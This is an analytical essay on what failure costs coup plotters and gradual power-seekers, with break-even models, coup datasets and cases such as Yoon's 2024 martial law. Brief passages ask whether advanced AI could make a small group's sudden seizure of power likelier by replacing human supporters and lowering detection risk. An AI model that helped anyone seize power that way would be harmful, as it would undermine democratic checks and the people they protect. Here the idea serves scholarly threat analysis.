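# What failure costs coup plotters and incremental power-seekers, and whether AI changes the calculation

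## What the two strategies are and what it means for each to fail

A coup d'état is a sudden, illegal attempt by people inside a state to remove the person who governs it. It is the most familiar way of taking power without winning an election. Elected presidents and prime ministers have also gathered power slowly, through new laws, judges and election rules, until little could stop them.

The two strategies appear to carry very different risks for those who try them. An officer whose coup fails can expect a court martial or worse. A president whose bill fails in parliament is normally still president the next day, and may come back with another bill. The size of the difference depends on how one defines a coup, a gradual power grab and a failure.

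### Coup attempts, coup plots and self-coups

Many researchers who count coups use the definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. A well-known example is the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, whose leaders deposed President Gorbachev for three days. The target has to be the chief executive, so the definition excludes the occasion in 1959 when the Argentine military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet but Frondizi himself stayed. The plotters have to belong to the state, which rules out rebel armies, popular uprisings and foreign invasions. They don't have to be soldiers, and Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962. An attempt can count even if no one dies, and most coups are bloodless.

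A coup plot is a conspiracy, real or alleged, that the authorities stop before any overt attempt. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot before anyone had moved to take power. It is unclear whether anyone would have.

A self-coup is an unconstitutional power grab by a leader who already holds office. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, attempted one on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through a blockade and voted to repeal the decree within hours (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

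Researchers define and classify self-coups differently. Powell and Thyne don't count them as coups, because the leader carries them out and nobody is trying to unseat him. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. Chin and Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, include only those by democratically elected leaders and count 46 since 1945. Zhu's *Autocoups Redefined* (2024) finds the concept too ambiguous and proposes a narrower one, covering only leaders who manipulate institutions to extend their time in office.

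### Incremental power-seeking and Bermeo's account of backsliding

Incremental power-seeking means gathering power through a series of limited steps, each often legal or arguably legal. The modern picture of it comes largely from *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016). Bermeo says democratic backsliding occurs when the people who run the state weaken or remove any of the political institutions that sustain a democracy. She divides it into six varieties and argues that the mix has changed since the Cold War. Open-ended military coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer by the time she wrote. "Promissory" coups, whose leaders promise early elections, made up a growing share of successful coups. Two slower methods, executive aggrandizement and the manipulation of elections long before polling day, were becoming more common.

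Executive aggrandizement is the central case of incremental power-seeking. An elected leader weakens the checks on the office one by one, using votes or legal decrees so that he can present each change as the will of the electorate. Bermeo's main example is Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. His government's 2004 revision of the penal code let prosecutors pursue journalists for discussing subjects the state found controversial. In 2010 he won a referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister direct control over appointments to the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. None of these steps looked like a coup, and a majority of voters had backed several of them.

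Bermeo argues that such steps meet little resistance because changes to electoral districts or voter registration are too technical to bring crowds into the streets, and because a leader can dismiss the judges and journalists who do object as special interests. Gradual erosion also lacks a single event for an opposition to rally around. Drawing on sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) similarly argue that incremental abuses divide and disorient the people who might oppose them. Foreign donors also now tend to cut aid after the illegal removal of an elected government, and Bermeo reads the turn to subtler methods as a rational response to that threat.

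Part of this picture is out of date. Bermeo found only one self-coup in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger, and took this as a sign of decline. But Chin and Wright place a third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1946 in the decade before their article, so incumbents have clearly not given up on sudden methods. Bermeo also argues that gradual backsliding is easier for a country to reverse, because power "can be clawed back" while some electoral competition survives. Her article does not measure whether leaders are more often imprisoned or left in peace after their changes are undone, which a would-be autocrat would want to know.

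### How each kind of attempt fails

A coup can fail before it starts, when someone informs on the plotters. It can also fail once it is under way, usually because too few soldiers join. Dia's attempt in Senegal failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Or the plotters can take power and lose it almost at once. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) records that General Echevarría moved against the Council of State in the Dominican Republic in January 1962, and that his own men arrested him when the attempt collapsed within 48 hours.

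The line between a reversed coup and a successful one is set by convention. Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Marshall and Marshall require a month. A junta that fell on its tenth day would therefore count as a success in the first dataset and a failure in the second, though its members would presumably face the same punishment.

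Incremental steps fail in more varied ways than coups do. A court may strike the measure down, the leader may lose the vote on it, or protests may force him to withdraw it. If he stays in office afterwards, the failure is a walk-back. But a failed step may also cost him his office or his liberty, which ends the series of steps. The ejection risk is the chance of that happening.

Two attempts to abolish presidential term limits show how far apart these outcomes can be. Ecuador's legislature abolished them in December 2015, but President Rafael Correa had already announced that he would not run in 2017. Bermeo attributes his retreat to mass protests, defeats in local elections and worsening economic incentives, among other things. Correa served out his current term. In Burkina Faso, President Blaise Compaoré pushed for a similar vote in October 2014 to extend his 27-year rule. Protesters stormed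 the National Assembly, and within days he had resigned and left the country under escort. Lucio Gutiérrez, an earlier president of Ecuador, also lost office. Marshall and Marshall record that after mass protests in 2005 against his attempts to control the judiciary, Congress removed him and he sought asylum in the Brazilian embassy.

The consequences of a failed self-coup resemble those of a failed coup much more than those of a failed bill. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Koo 2026, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). Prosecutors had sought the death penalty. He appealed that sentence, and in July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year term, according to Kim. In December an appellate court cut another sentence,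 for ordering drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

Yoon's case is severe, but leaders who fail in a self-coup usually lose office. Chin and Wright found only one, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who failed and then held on for more than a year to the end of his term. After the flawed election of 1994, he had to accept a new one in 1996 in which he would not be a candidate. The sample is small, since with 46 attempts and a success rate above four in five, at most nine can have failed. Still, it suggests that holding office does not by itself give a leader the option of retreat, which seems to depend on the method used.

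### The claim to be tested

The contrast between the two strategies, and the worry about AI that people attach to it, comes down to three statements:

1. People who plot or attempt a coup and fail pay a heavy penalty, where the penalty is whatever the person loses, from a demotion to his life.
2. People who take an incremental step and fail can usually walk it back, stay in place and try again.
3. Advanced AI might raise the odds of a sudden seizure enough to offset this difference, for instance by doing work that once needed many human supporters.

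These claims can be true or false separately, although the one about AI depends on the other two. Widespread clemency for failed plotters would weaken the case that they suffer heavily when a coup fails, and a long list of leaders like Compaoré would weaken the case that incremental power-seekers lose little when they fail. If failed plotters seldom suffered much, AI would have little to offset. If AI helped incremental power-seekers just as much as plotters, the balance between the strategies might not change.

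### Why the comparison is difficult

Different kinds of people choose each strategy. Coup-makers come from every level of the armed forces. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) separate coups "from above", by leading officers, from coups "from below", by officers of the lower and middle ranks who stand outside the political elite. Incremental power-seekers of the kind Bermeo describes are already heads of government, and she observes that aggrandizement happens where a majority in favour of it is already forming. A captain cannot use incremental methods such as calling a referendum, so if captains go to prison more often than presidents, the reason may be their position rather than their method.

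Self-coups partly avoid this problem, because a leader who attempts one holds the same sort of office as a leader who proceeds by steps. The comparison is still imperfect, because a leader who can win the votes has little need of troops, so those who do send troops may be unusually weak. Erdoğan and Correa had strong parties and legislatures that would pass their laws, while Yoon faced an opposition-controlled National Assembly and seems to have acted without the prior support of his own party's leaders.

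Some alleged plots may never have existed. Rulers have a reason to invent them, because they can use a plot to justify emergency powers and the arrest of rivals. Powell and Thyne checked the events in fourteen earlier datasets and rejected about 810, including 167 because nobody had made an overt attempt. Most of those 167 were plots and rumours. Marshall and Marshall keep plots in their data but list alleged ones separately, and warn that authorities often use such allegations to justify repression of opposition leaders. A study of penalties that includes alleged plots will count purges of innocent rivals as the punishment of plotters, while one that excludes them will also miss every real conspirator whom the police caught early.

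Many failed incremental steps, by contrast, leave no trace. When a president quietly drops a draft decree after a bad meeting with his coalition partners, it doesn't make world news the way soldiers outside a parliament do. Bermeo's definition in a way makes this worse, because aggrandizement "occurs" when a leader weakens a check, and a leader who tries and fails has no obvious place in it. The failures that do enter the record will tend to be those that grew into crises, as in Burkina Faso, and counting only these would make gradual methods look more dangerous for leaders than they are.

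It is also unclear which outcomes to compare. A coup is usually a single gamble, while an incremental power-seeker takes many, and even a small risk of removal at each step adds up. Penalties can also come late. Courts were still revising Yoon's sentences two years after his six hours of martial law, and a leader who safely reverses a step may face trial after leaving office. Finally, leaders lose office for many reasons. Each of Correa's three elected predecessors left early, so some of the risk he ran came with being president of Ecuador.

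### What the evidence can show

Decision models can show how likely success must be for a plot to be worth attempting, given an assumed penalty, but their inputs have to come from elsewhere. Event datasets show how often plots succeed or fail. The largest is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which currently lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. These totals depend on how events are classified. In 2024, for example, the Cline Center reclassified an attempted coup in Brazil as a conspiracy. In *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) set out to add what they found missing from earlier global data, which was who the coup-makers were and what they wanted.

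Counts of coups provide much less information about punishment. Marshall and Marshall give the number of people killed in each event, including executed plotters where reports mention them, but a death toll leaves out prison, exile and dismissal. Finding those punishments requires trial records and studies of purges. For incremental power-seeking, the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook* (2025) is part of an effort to record erosion event by event, which is detailed enough to follow a failed step if someone reported it. Individual cases can show why one leader could retreat and another could not, but not how common either outcome is.

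The evidence on AI is different because there are no recorded AI-enabled coups to count. Scenario analysis can describe how a small group might replace its human supporters with machines and what could go wrong in the process. Tests and observations of existing AI systems can show whether they help with such work today, refuse, or leave traces that investigators could follow, but test results cannot establish the probability that a real seizure of power would succeed.

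## How likely success must be before a plot is worth the risk

An officer considering a coup may take power, fail and be punished, or stay loyal and accept whatever that brings. If he can put a rough value on each outcome, he can work out how likely success must be for the attempt to be worth making.

### The break-even probability

Let V be the value of success to the plotter, L the loss he suffers if he fails, and A the value of his best alternative, which is usually to stay in post and do nothing. All three count from his present position, so A = 0 means that his life goes on as before, and a negative A means that he expects to lose something even if he stays loyal. With a chance p of success, the attempt is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. The plotter breaks even when this equals A:

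pV − (1 − p)L = A

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (A + L) / (V + L)

All the numbers in the examples that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured the value of a presidency against the value of a life. Only the proportions matter, though, since multiplying V, L and A by the same factor leaves p* unchanged. With V fixed at 10, three plotters might face these choices:

| If he fails | If he does nothing | L | A | p* |
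|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or long imprisonment | Life goes on as before | 20 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Exile | Life goes on as before | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Death or long imprisonment | He expects a purge | 20 | −5 | 0.50 |

When A is zero, the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of prize to penalty, so doubling V helps the plotter as much as halving L. Either change lowers the first plotter's break-even probability from 0.67 to 0.50. Increasing the penalty has a diminishing effect. Raising L from 5 to 20 adds 0.33 to the break-even probability, while raising it from 20 to 80 adds only 0.22. A severe penalty also does nothing to deter a plotter who expects to lose just as much by staying quiet. If L = 20 and A = −20, p* is zero, so any chance of success is worth taking.

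### Officers who expect a purge

The third row of the table describes a common situation. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) gives several examples of commanders who struck after a ruler had moved against them. President Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. In Guinea-Bissau, President Vieira dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, in 1998, and Mané promptly rebelled. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf in 1999 while the general was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new army chief, and within 17 hours they had taken the main state buildings and arrested the new chief and Sharif.

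Rulers know that a purge can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent, and Sudduth's model shows when they will purge anyway. The officers have a chance p₁ of overthrowing the ruler now. Their chance later would be p₂, but a purge of intensity c reduces it to p₂ / (1 + c). They strike now if p₁ is greater than that reduced chance. Suppose they are temporarily weak, with p₁ = 0.3, and expect to recover to p₂ = 0.6. The ruler can then purge up to c = 1, which halves their later chance to 0.3, and they will still wait. If they are at full strength, so that p₁ = p₂, any purge provokes a coup.

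Sudduth therefore expects rulers to purge when the danger of a coup is low, contrary to the usual view that they purge when they feel most threatened. One such time is just after a successful coup, when few officers would back another. Sudduth tested the argument on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and reports strong support for it.

The figure of 0.50 is therefore less encouraging for plotters than it looks. Officers who expect a purge need a lower chance of success to justify a coup, but a careful ruler will purge those least likely to succeed, and many of them won't have even that lower chance. Amin and Musharraf were strong enough to win, so their rulers seem to have misjudged them. Under the model, A should also include the value of waiting, because an officer who doesn't act against today's purge may still be able to strike next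 year.

### The risk of discovery

A plot fails if the authorities discover it beforehand, so a chance d of discovery lowers its overall chance of success from p to (1 − d)p. A plan that has an 80% chance of working if it stays secret (p = 0.8), and a 40% chance of being discovered (d = 0.4), has an overall chance of 48%. That is high enough for the plotter who faces only exile, slightly too low for the one who expects a purge, and too low for the one who risks death and is otherwise safe.

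Detection also limits how much good planning can help. Even a plan that is certain to work if it goes undetected has an overall chance of only 1 − d, so a plotter who needs 0.67 should give up once d exceeds one third. In the example, perfecting the plan would raise the overall chance from 0.48 to 0.60, while halving the detection risk would raise it to 0.64.

Plotters need other people, and any of them may talk. If each recruit independently has a 5% chance of revealing the plot, the risk of detection is 40% with ten recruits and 64% with twenty. But recruits also make the plan more likely to work, so plotters have to weigh the risk of detection against the risk of failing with too few people. Anything that let them do the same work with fewer people, as some fear advanced AI might, would reduce d without reducing p.

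These calculations assume that the authorities punish a discovered plot as harshly as a failed coup. If the penalty for discovery is only 5, while the penalty for a failed coup is still 20, the same plan is worth 0.6 × (8 − 4) − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, which is slightly positive instead of negative. Leniency towards conspirators caught before they act can make plotting worthwhile even where failed coups end in executions.

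### The slow route as a series of steps

An incremental power-seeker faces a different kind of gamble, because he can often try a failed step again. Suppose he needs n steps. Each attempt at a step succeeds with chance r. If it fails, there is an ejection risk e that he loses office or liberty, and otherwise he tries again. Let w be the chance that he eventually wins the step. He can win it at the first attempt, or fail, survive and be back where he started:

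w = r + (1 − r)(1 − e)w

Solving for w gives

w = r / (r + (1 − r)e)

and the chance of completing the whole series is w multiplied by itself n times. With ten steps and a 70% chance of success at each attempt, the results depend heavily on e:

| Ejection risk after each failure | Chance of eventually winning one step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 14% |
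| 1 | 0.70 | 3% |

At e = 1 every failure is final, so the slow route requires a leader to win ten gambles in a row. He would do far better to attempt a single coup with a 48% chance of success. The advantage of moving slowly therefore comes entirely from being able to survive failures, and small steps are of little use to a ruler whose opponents can remove him whenever one fails.

The penalty for ejection matters too. Even at e = 0.1, the chance of completing the series is 66%, just below the 67% a plotter needs when the penalty for failure is 20. This apparently safe strategy would not quite be worth starting if ejected incrementalists could expect the same treatment as failed coup-makers. If the penalty is only 5, as for exile in the earlier example, the series is worth about 4.9 on average and stays worthwhile until e reaches roughly 0.27. The case for the slow route therefore depends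 on how often failed steps end in ejection and what happens to the leaders afterwards, and both need evidence.

In some ways the model undervalues the slow route. It assigns no value to partial success, though a leader who wins seven steps and stops may hold a good deal of power. If partial success counts, the order of the steps matters. Suppose seven of them carry an ejection risk of 0.1 and the other three carry 0.5. The chance of winning all ten is 42% in any order, but a leader who takes the safer steps first has a 75% chance of winning those seven, and can then decide whether to risk what he has gained.

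The model is also too simple because it treats every attempt as independent. A president who has packed the constitutional court will probably find the next step easier and a failure less dangerous. But a defeat, such as a lost referendum, may reveal that he is weak and encourage his opponents, so that r falls and e rises. The 66% figure would then be much too high.

### Tullock on private rewards and penalties

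The break-even formula counts only what the plotter himself gains and loses. The economist Gordon Tullock gave the classic reason for this in *The paradox of revolution* (1971), which applied the logic of collective action to revolt. David Henderson, who heard him present the paper that year, summarises the argument for Econlib (2011). One person's decision to join a revolution hardly changes its chance of success, and if the revolution brings better government, people who stayed at home benefit too. But a government can target its punishment at those who took part. Someone deciding whether to join therefore weighs the risk of severe punishment against a tiny share of a public benefit, and will stay at home unless he expects a reward for taking part, such as a post in the new government.

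Tullock saw support for this in the number of revolutionaries who already belong to the government they are trying to overthrow, and so are well placed to take over the vacant offices. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, points out that the argument fits coups better than mass uprisings. Crowds do sometimes help bring down regimes, although hardly anyone in them can expect a government post. Apolte allows for this by adding benefits that people get from the act itself, such as the feeling of taking part in a historic moment.

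For participants who want office, Apolte's equation has the same form as the break-even calculation with A = 0, because they are rewarded only if the government falls and punished only if it survives. He also assumes that people differ in how heavily they weigh the punishment, and that the government's chance of surviving depends on how many members of the group turn against it. Each member therefore has to guess what the others will do.

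This produces a tipping point. If people expect less disloyalty than that, potential rebels drop out, which makes rebellion even less attractive, and the movement collapses. If they expect more, rebellion attracts more people until everyone has joined. Suppose the reward is 10, the government has a 90% chance of surviving if nobody in the group defects, and members differ in how heavily they weigh the punishment, from its face value to double that. In Apolte's equations, raising the punishment from 5 to 20 then moves the tipping point from 33% of the group to about 75%.

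So the penalty discourages each plotter and also raises the number of comrades he must be able to count on, when asking them is dangerous. A coup that would very likely succeed if everyone followed its leader can still fail because too few people believe the others will follow.

### What a successful plotter can do with power

The value of success also varies, because a coup leader who seizes power may have to give it up, and a plotter should consider this in advance. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) models a plotter who makes two choices. He first decides whether to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability α. If it succeeds, he either tries to keep power, which works with probability β and is worth 1 if it does, or holds elections, which are worth t_m, the value to him of the policies the median voter would choose. Failure at either stage is worth 0, and leaving the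 government alone is worth t_sq.

After a successful coup, he keeps power if β is at least t_m and otherwise calls elections. The value V of a successful coup is therefore the larger of β and t_m, and he attempts one only if αV is at least t_sq. Suppose the present government is worth 0.3 to him (t_sq), elections are worth 0.5 (t_m), and he would have a 60% chance of holding on to power (β). He would keep power, so V is 0.6 and he needs a 50% chance of success to attempt the coup. If foreign donors make military rule so hard to sustain that β drops to 0.2, he would hold elections instead, so V falls to 0.5 and he needs a 60% chance of success.

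Some plotters will act even though they expect to hand over power. When a corrupt or repressive government has moved far from what voters want, an officer who shares the voters' views gains by removing it and calling an election. Goemans and Marinov place the Turkish coup of 1960 and the Portuguese coup of 1974 in this group. A coup against a government that has just won a fair election offers no such gain, because a new vote would probably produce the same policies. It makes sense only for someone who intends to stay in power.

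Their model has no separate term for the penalty. It sets the worst outcome at 0, so t_sq already includes whatever the plotter stands to lose. This doesn't change the break-even probability. In the first row of the earlier table, counting failure as 0 makes loyalty worth 20 and victory worth 30, and the answer is still 0.67. But the model can't be used to isolate the effect of changing the penalty, and it gives the same value to a junta that falls after a year and an attempt that collapses on the first night.

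Goemans and Marinov studied more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. They found that most successful coup leaders before the end of the Cold War kept power for themselves, while 74% of successful coups after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years. After the Cold War, countries that depended on Western aid were especially likely to hold such elections. *Putsch for Democracy*, a 2008 draft of the paper, notes that since 1997 American law has required the president to suspend aid to a country after a coup. The published version, *Coups and Democracy*, argues that such pressure also helps explain why coups became rarer after 1991.

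If that is right, coups can become less common because seizing power is worth less, even if governments treat failed plotters the same way as before. A fall in the number of attempts is therefore weak evidence that harsher punishment deters plotters.

### How the penalty for a coup protects a gradual dictator

The same penalty affects the people who might stop an incremental power-seeker. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik models a dictator who can use his position to gain power at the expense of his ruling coalition. Its members can try to deter him by threatening a coup. No court can make the dictator keep his bargain with them, so anyone who wants to halt his gains by force must plot a coup and accept the risks.

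*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009) works out when such a threat is believable. An ally who supports the ruler receives a share of the spoils, b, if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who joins a challenger receives the reward the challenger offers, minus a punishment L if the rebellion fails. The reward may be worth something even in defeat, because a failed rebel can still be second in command of a movement in exile.

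Each ally has only a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of the reward, since talk of replacing a dictator has to take place in secret. An ally who is just undecided can't tell whether his own estimate is higher or lower than the others', so he regards every level of turnout as equally likely. If a share ρ of the allies must join for the rebellion to succeed, the chance that too few will do so is therefore also ρ. Supporting the ruler is worth ρb to him, and rebelling is worth the reward minus ρL. The two are equal when

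reward = ρ(L + b)

and he rebels only if he expects more than that. Heavier punishment raises the threshold, as does a larger share of the spoils. A ruler can therefore use one in place of the other, and harsh treatment of failed rebels lets him pay his remaining allies less.

The share of allies who must desert the ruler for a rebellion to succeed, ρ, depends on how much power he already holds. Suppose it takes 60% of the total power in the country to govern. If the ruler personally controls 20%, half of his allies must desert. If he controls 30%, two thirds must, and as his share approaches 40%, nearly all of them must.

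Each gain thus makes the next one harder to resist, and a heavy penalty magnifies the effect. If b is 2 and the punishment is 20, the reward needed to bring an ally into a rebellion rises from 11 to about 14.7 when the ruler's own power grows from 20% to 30%. With a punishment of only 5, it rises from 3.5 to about 4.7. The same gain in power therefore gives the ruler roughly three times as much extra protection under the heavier punishment. In the step-by-step model, a severe penalty for coups lowers the incrementalist's ejection risk.

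Boix and Svolik illustrate the shift in power with the Soviet Politburo. By the purges of 1936–38, Stalin had gathered so much power that his colleagues could no longer unseat him. The Politburo's formal rules had hardly changed, but he decided who met, when and about what. After his death the leaders shared power more evenly, which left them able to challenge Khrushchev. In 1957 several of them feared that his growing unilateralism was a prelude to their own removal, and they tried unsuccessfully to oust him.

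The argument applies less directly to elected leaders of the kind Bermeo describes. Their opponents can sue, vote or campaign without risking a plotter's punishment, so a severe law against coups gives such a leader little protection at first. It protects him more as he removes the legal ways to oppose him. Even in a dictatorship, it matters how professional the army is. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that the commanders of a professional military can make believable threats to oust a dictator who doesn't share power, and that his best response is to accept institutions that force him to consult them. Such officers may be able to check him without rebelling.

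### Risk, overconfidence, comrades and families

All these models assume that plotters respond to odds and payoffs, and some evidence supports this. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* found that a recession in the previous year raises the probability of a coup attempt by 47% on average. A recession could make loyalty less rewarding, because the state has less to share out, or it could make success more likely by weakening the government, and the finding doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

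Following Apolte, we can account for people's different attitudes to risk by multiplying the penalty by a personal weight. With V = 10, L = 20 and A = 0, a cautious officer who gives the penalty double weight needs an 80% chance of success, while a reckless one who gives it half weight needs 50%. Since a coup needs only a few willing leaders, the attitudes of the boldest officers in the right posts may matter more than those of the average officer.

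Overconfidence causes a similar selection problem. Even if an officer corps judges its chances correctly on average, as Boix and Svolik assume allies do, the officers who act will tend to be those whose estimates are too high. An officer who believes he has a 70% chance will go ahead in the first example, where he needs 67%. If his true chance is 50%, the attempt is worth −5 to him. Some mistakes are also hard to foresee. During the Spanish attempt of 1981, according to Goemans and Marinov, the plotters forgot to cut the king's telephone line, and he used it to tell loyal officers to stay out. A low success rate among real coups therefore wouldn't prove that plotters had little to lose by failing, since many may have misjudged their odds.

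Loyalty to comrades can lower or raise the probability of success a plotter needs. If refusing to join friends would cause him 3 in shame or lost standing, A falls to −3 and his break-even probability drops from 0.67 to 0.57. If he also cares about what would happen to them after a failure, his own loss might rise from 20 to 26, which raises the break-even probability to 0.72 when A is zero. Conspirators can also use punishment to discourage hanging back. *On the tendency of revolutions to devour their own children* argues that revolutionaries can overcome Tullock's paradox by punishing the comrades who contribute least.

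Groups can also hide who went first. *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* describes how eighteenth-century merchant sailors organized mutinies that nobody wanted to lead. They signed their names in a circle, called a round robin, so that the captain could not tell from the paper who the leader was. This lowered the leader's expected penalty without changing the punishment for mutiny.

L should also include penalties on the plotter's family, since many people would accept a risk for themselves that they would not accept for their children. If the threat to his relatives doubles L from 20 to 40, a plotter who would be safe if he did nothing needs an 80% chance of success. But the threat deters plotting only if loyalty keeps the family safe. Suppose the ruler also punishes the relatives of officers he purges, so that an officer who expects a purge would lose 25 rather than 5 by doing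 nothing. His break-even probability is then (−25 + 40) / (10 + 40), or 30%, compared with 50% if the ruler spared families after both failed coups and purges.

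## How often coups succeed and whether harsher penalties deter them

The break-even probabilities in the examples above ranged from zero to 80%. About half of the known coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. Those odds would be good enough for an officer who risks only exile, but not for one who risks death and could safely do nothing. Most people who consider a coup probably face worse odds, because those with good odds are more likely to go ahead, and because the usual counts leave out plots that the authorities stopped early.

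### Counts of coup attempts

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. By 2023 their updated list contained 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. The Cline Center's list has 880 attempts, excluding conspiracies. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz compared their own list of military coups with five others, including Marshall and Marshall's, in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021).

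| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2023 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

Differing definitions explain some of the spread. Marshall and Marshall count a coup as successful only if it lasts at least a month, which lowers their rate, while Albrecht and colleagues require ten days. The Cline Center's figure may be higher partly because it includes self-coups, which usually succeed. Even lists with similar totals contain different events. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups and added 37 others.

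The compilers of these datasets also borrow cases from one another, so the datasets' rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015), Marshall and Marshall added some cases to their list in 2011 after comparing it with Powell and Thyne's. The Cline Center added 161 events in its updates of January 2025 and February 2026. Only 48 came from its ordinary annual review, while 66 came from events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus, the dataset compiled by Chin and colleagues.

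Every list of coups probably misses more failures than successes, because a new president is hard to overlook, while foreign newspapers may ignore an attempt that collapses inside one barracks. Powell and Thyne could find no evidence for 171 of the events in earlier datasets. A few seem to have been data-entry errors, but scholars with local knowledge or better access to foreign sources may have known about others. If all 171 had been real attempts that failed, the success rate up to 2010 would have been 36%.

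### Senior officers usually win and junior officers usually lose

Success rates also differ greatly between types of plotters. Albrecht and colleagues call the leaders of coups from above "elite officers", a group that includes defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta. They count all other plotters as "combat officers", whatever their rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. The first was a combat officer coup and the second an elite one, because by 1954 he sat in the junta.

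Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that senior officers are better at coordinating a coup. They also cite the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argued that junior officers struggle to make their victory look certain.

In the earlier examples, a 76% chance of success would justify risking death, but a 29% chance would not quite justify risking exile. Combat officers still led 286 of the 477 attempts, including 36 of the 54 since 2000. Some may have expected a purge or misjudged their chances, and some may have valued power more, or feared punishment less, than the examples assume, but we can't tell which from success rates.

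### Who goes ahead and who gets caught first

If people attempt coups mostly when they expect to win, the success rate among attempts will be higher than the chance that most potential plotters face. Suppose that 100 groups of officers consider a coup. Forty would have a 60% chance of success, and the other sixty would have a 10% chance. If groups act only when their chance is at least 50%, only the forty go ahead, and about 24 succeed. A researcher who counts attempts would find a success rate of about 60%, but the average chance across all 100 groups was 30%.

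Leaving out discovered plots raises the success rate further. Counting the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies as failures lowers its rate from 54% to 41%. Those conspiracies make up 24% of all the events it records, which gives a crude estimate of the risk of detection. At that risk, a plotter who needs a 67% overall chance of success must have a plan that would work 88% of the time if it stayed secret.

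The true risk of detection could be higher or lower than it appears. Rulers invent some plots, which makes discovery look more common than it is. But some real conspiracies end in unreported arrests, and conspirators abandon others before anyone finds out. Abandoned plots are especially hard to count because the plotters gain nothing and may lose nothing.

### Zhu's model of selection

Zhu's *Leadership transitions and survival* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, includes a statistical model of how expected success drives coup attempts. Its results deserve more caution than those of a peer-reviewed article.

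Zhu starts from the break-even calculation with A = 0. Since nobody can measure the prize or the penalty, Zhu treats them as roughly equal, which gives a break-even probability of 50%. Zhu hypothesizes that plotters act when they believe their chance of success is at least 50%, and notes that the actual success rate, 49.9%, is very close to that threshold.

The match is weaker than it seems. If every plotter needed at least a 50% chance and judged his chances correctly, the success rate would be well above 50%, because some of those who acted would have had a 70% or 90% chance. A rate of 50% means that many plotters either acted on worse odds or overestimated their chances. Zhu acknowledges that some plotters are irrational or act to save themselves. Venezuelan plotters failed in all 13 attempts in Zhu's tally, which is unlikely if they acted only when the odds were good. Treating the penalty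 as equal to the prize also assumes the size of the penalty, which is part of what needs to be explained.

The statistical model has two stages. The first estimates how likely a country is to have a coup attempt in a given year, based on its regime type, economic performance, political violence and number of earlier coups. The second estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed, using only the years in which one took place. The model also estimates the correlation between the unmeasured influences on attempts and those on success. If plotters know something researchers can't see, such as that the palace guard is on their side, they should be more likely both to act and to win, so the correlation should be positive.

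Zhu found that the number of coup attempts depended heavily on the type of regime. Military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years (one country in one year) but more than 22% of coup attempts. Regimes with a dominant party, such as Mexico's under the PRI, account for 22.6% of country-years but 16.7% of attempts. About half of attempts succeeded under each type of regime, and most of the factors in the second stage had no clear effect on success. The exception was income, with coups succeeding less often in richer countries.

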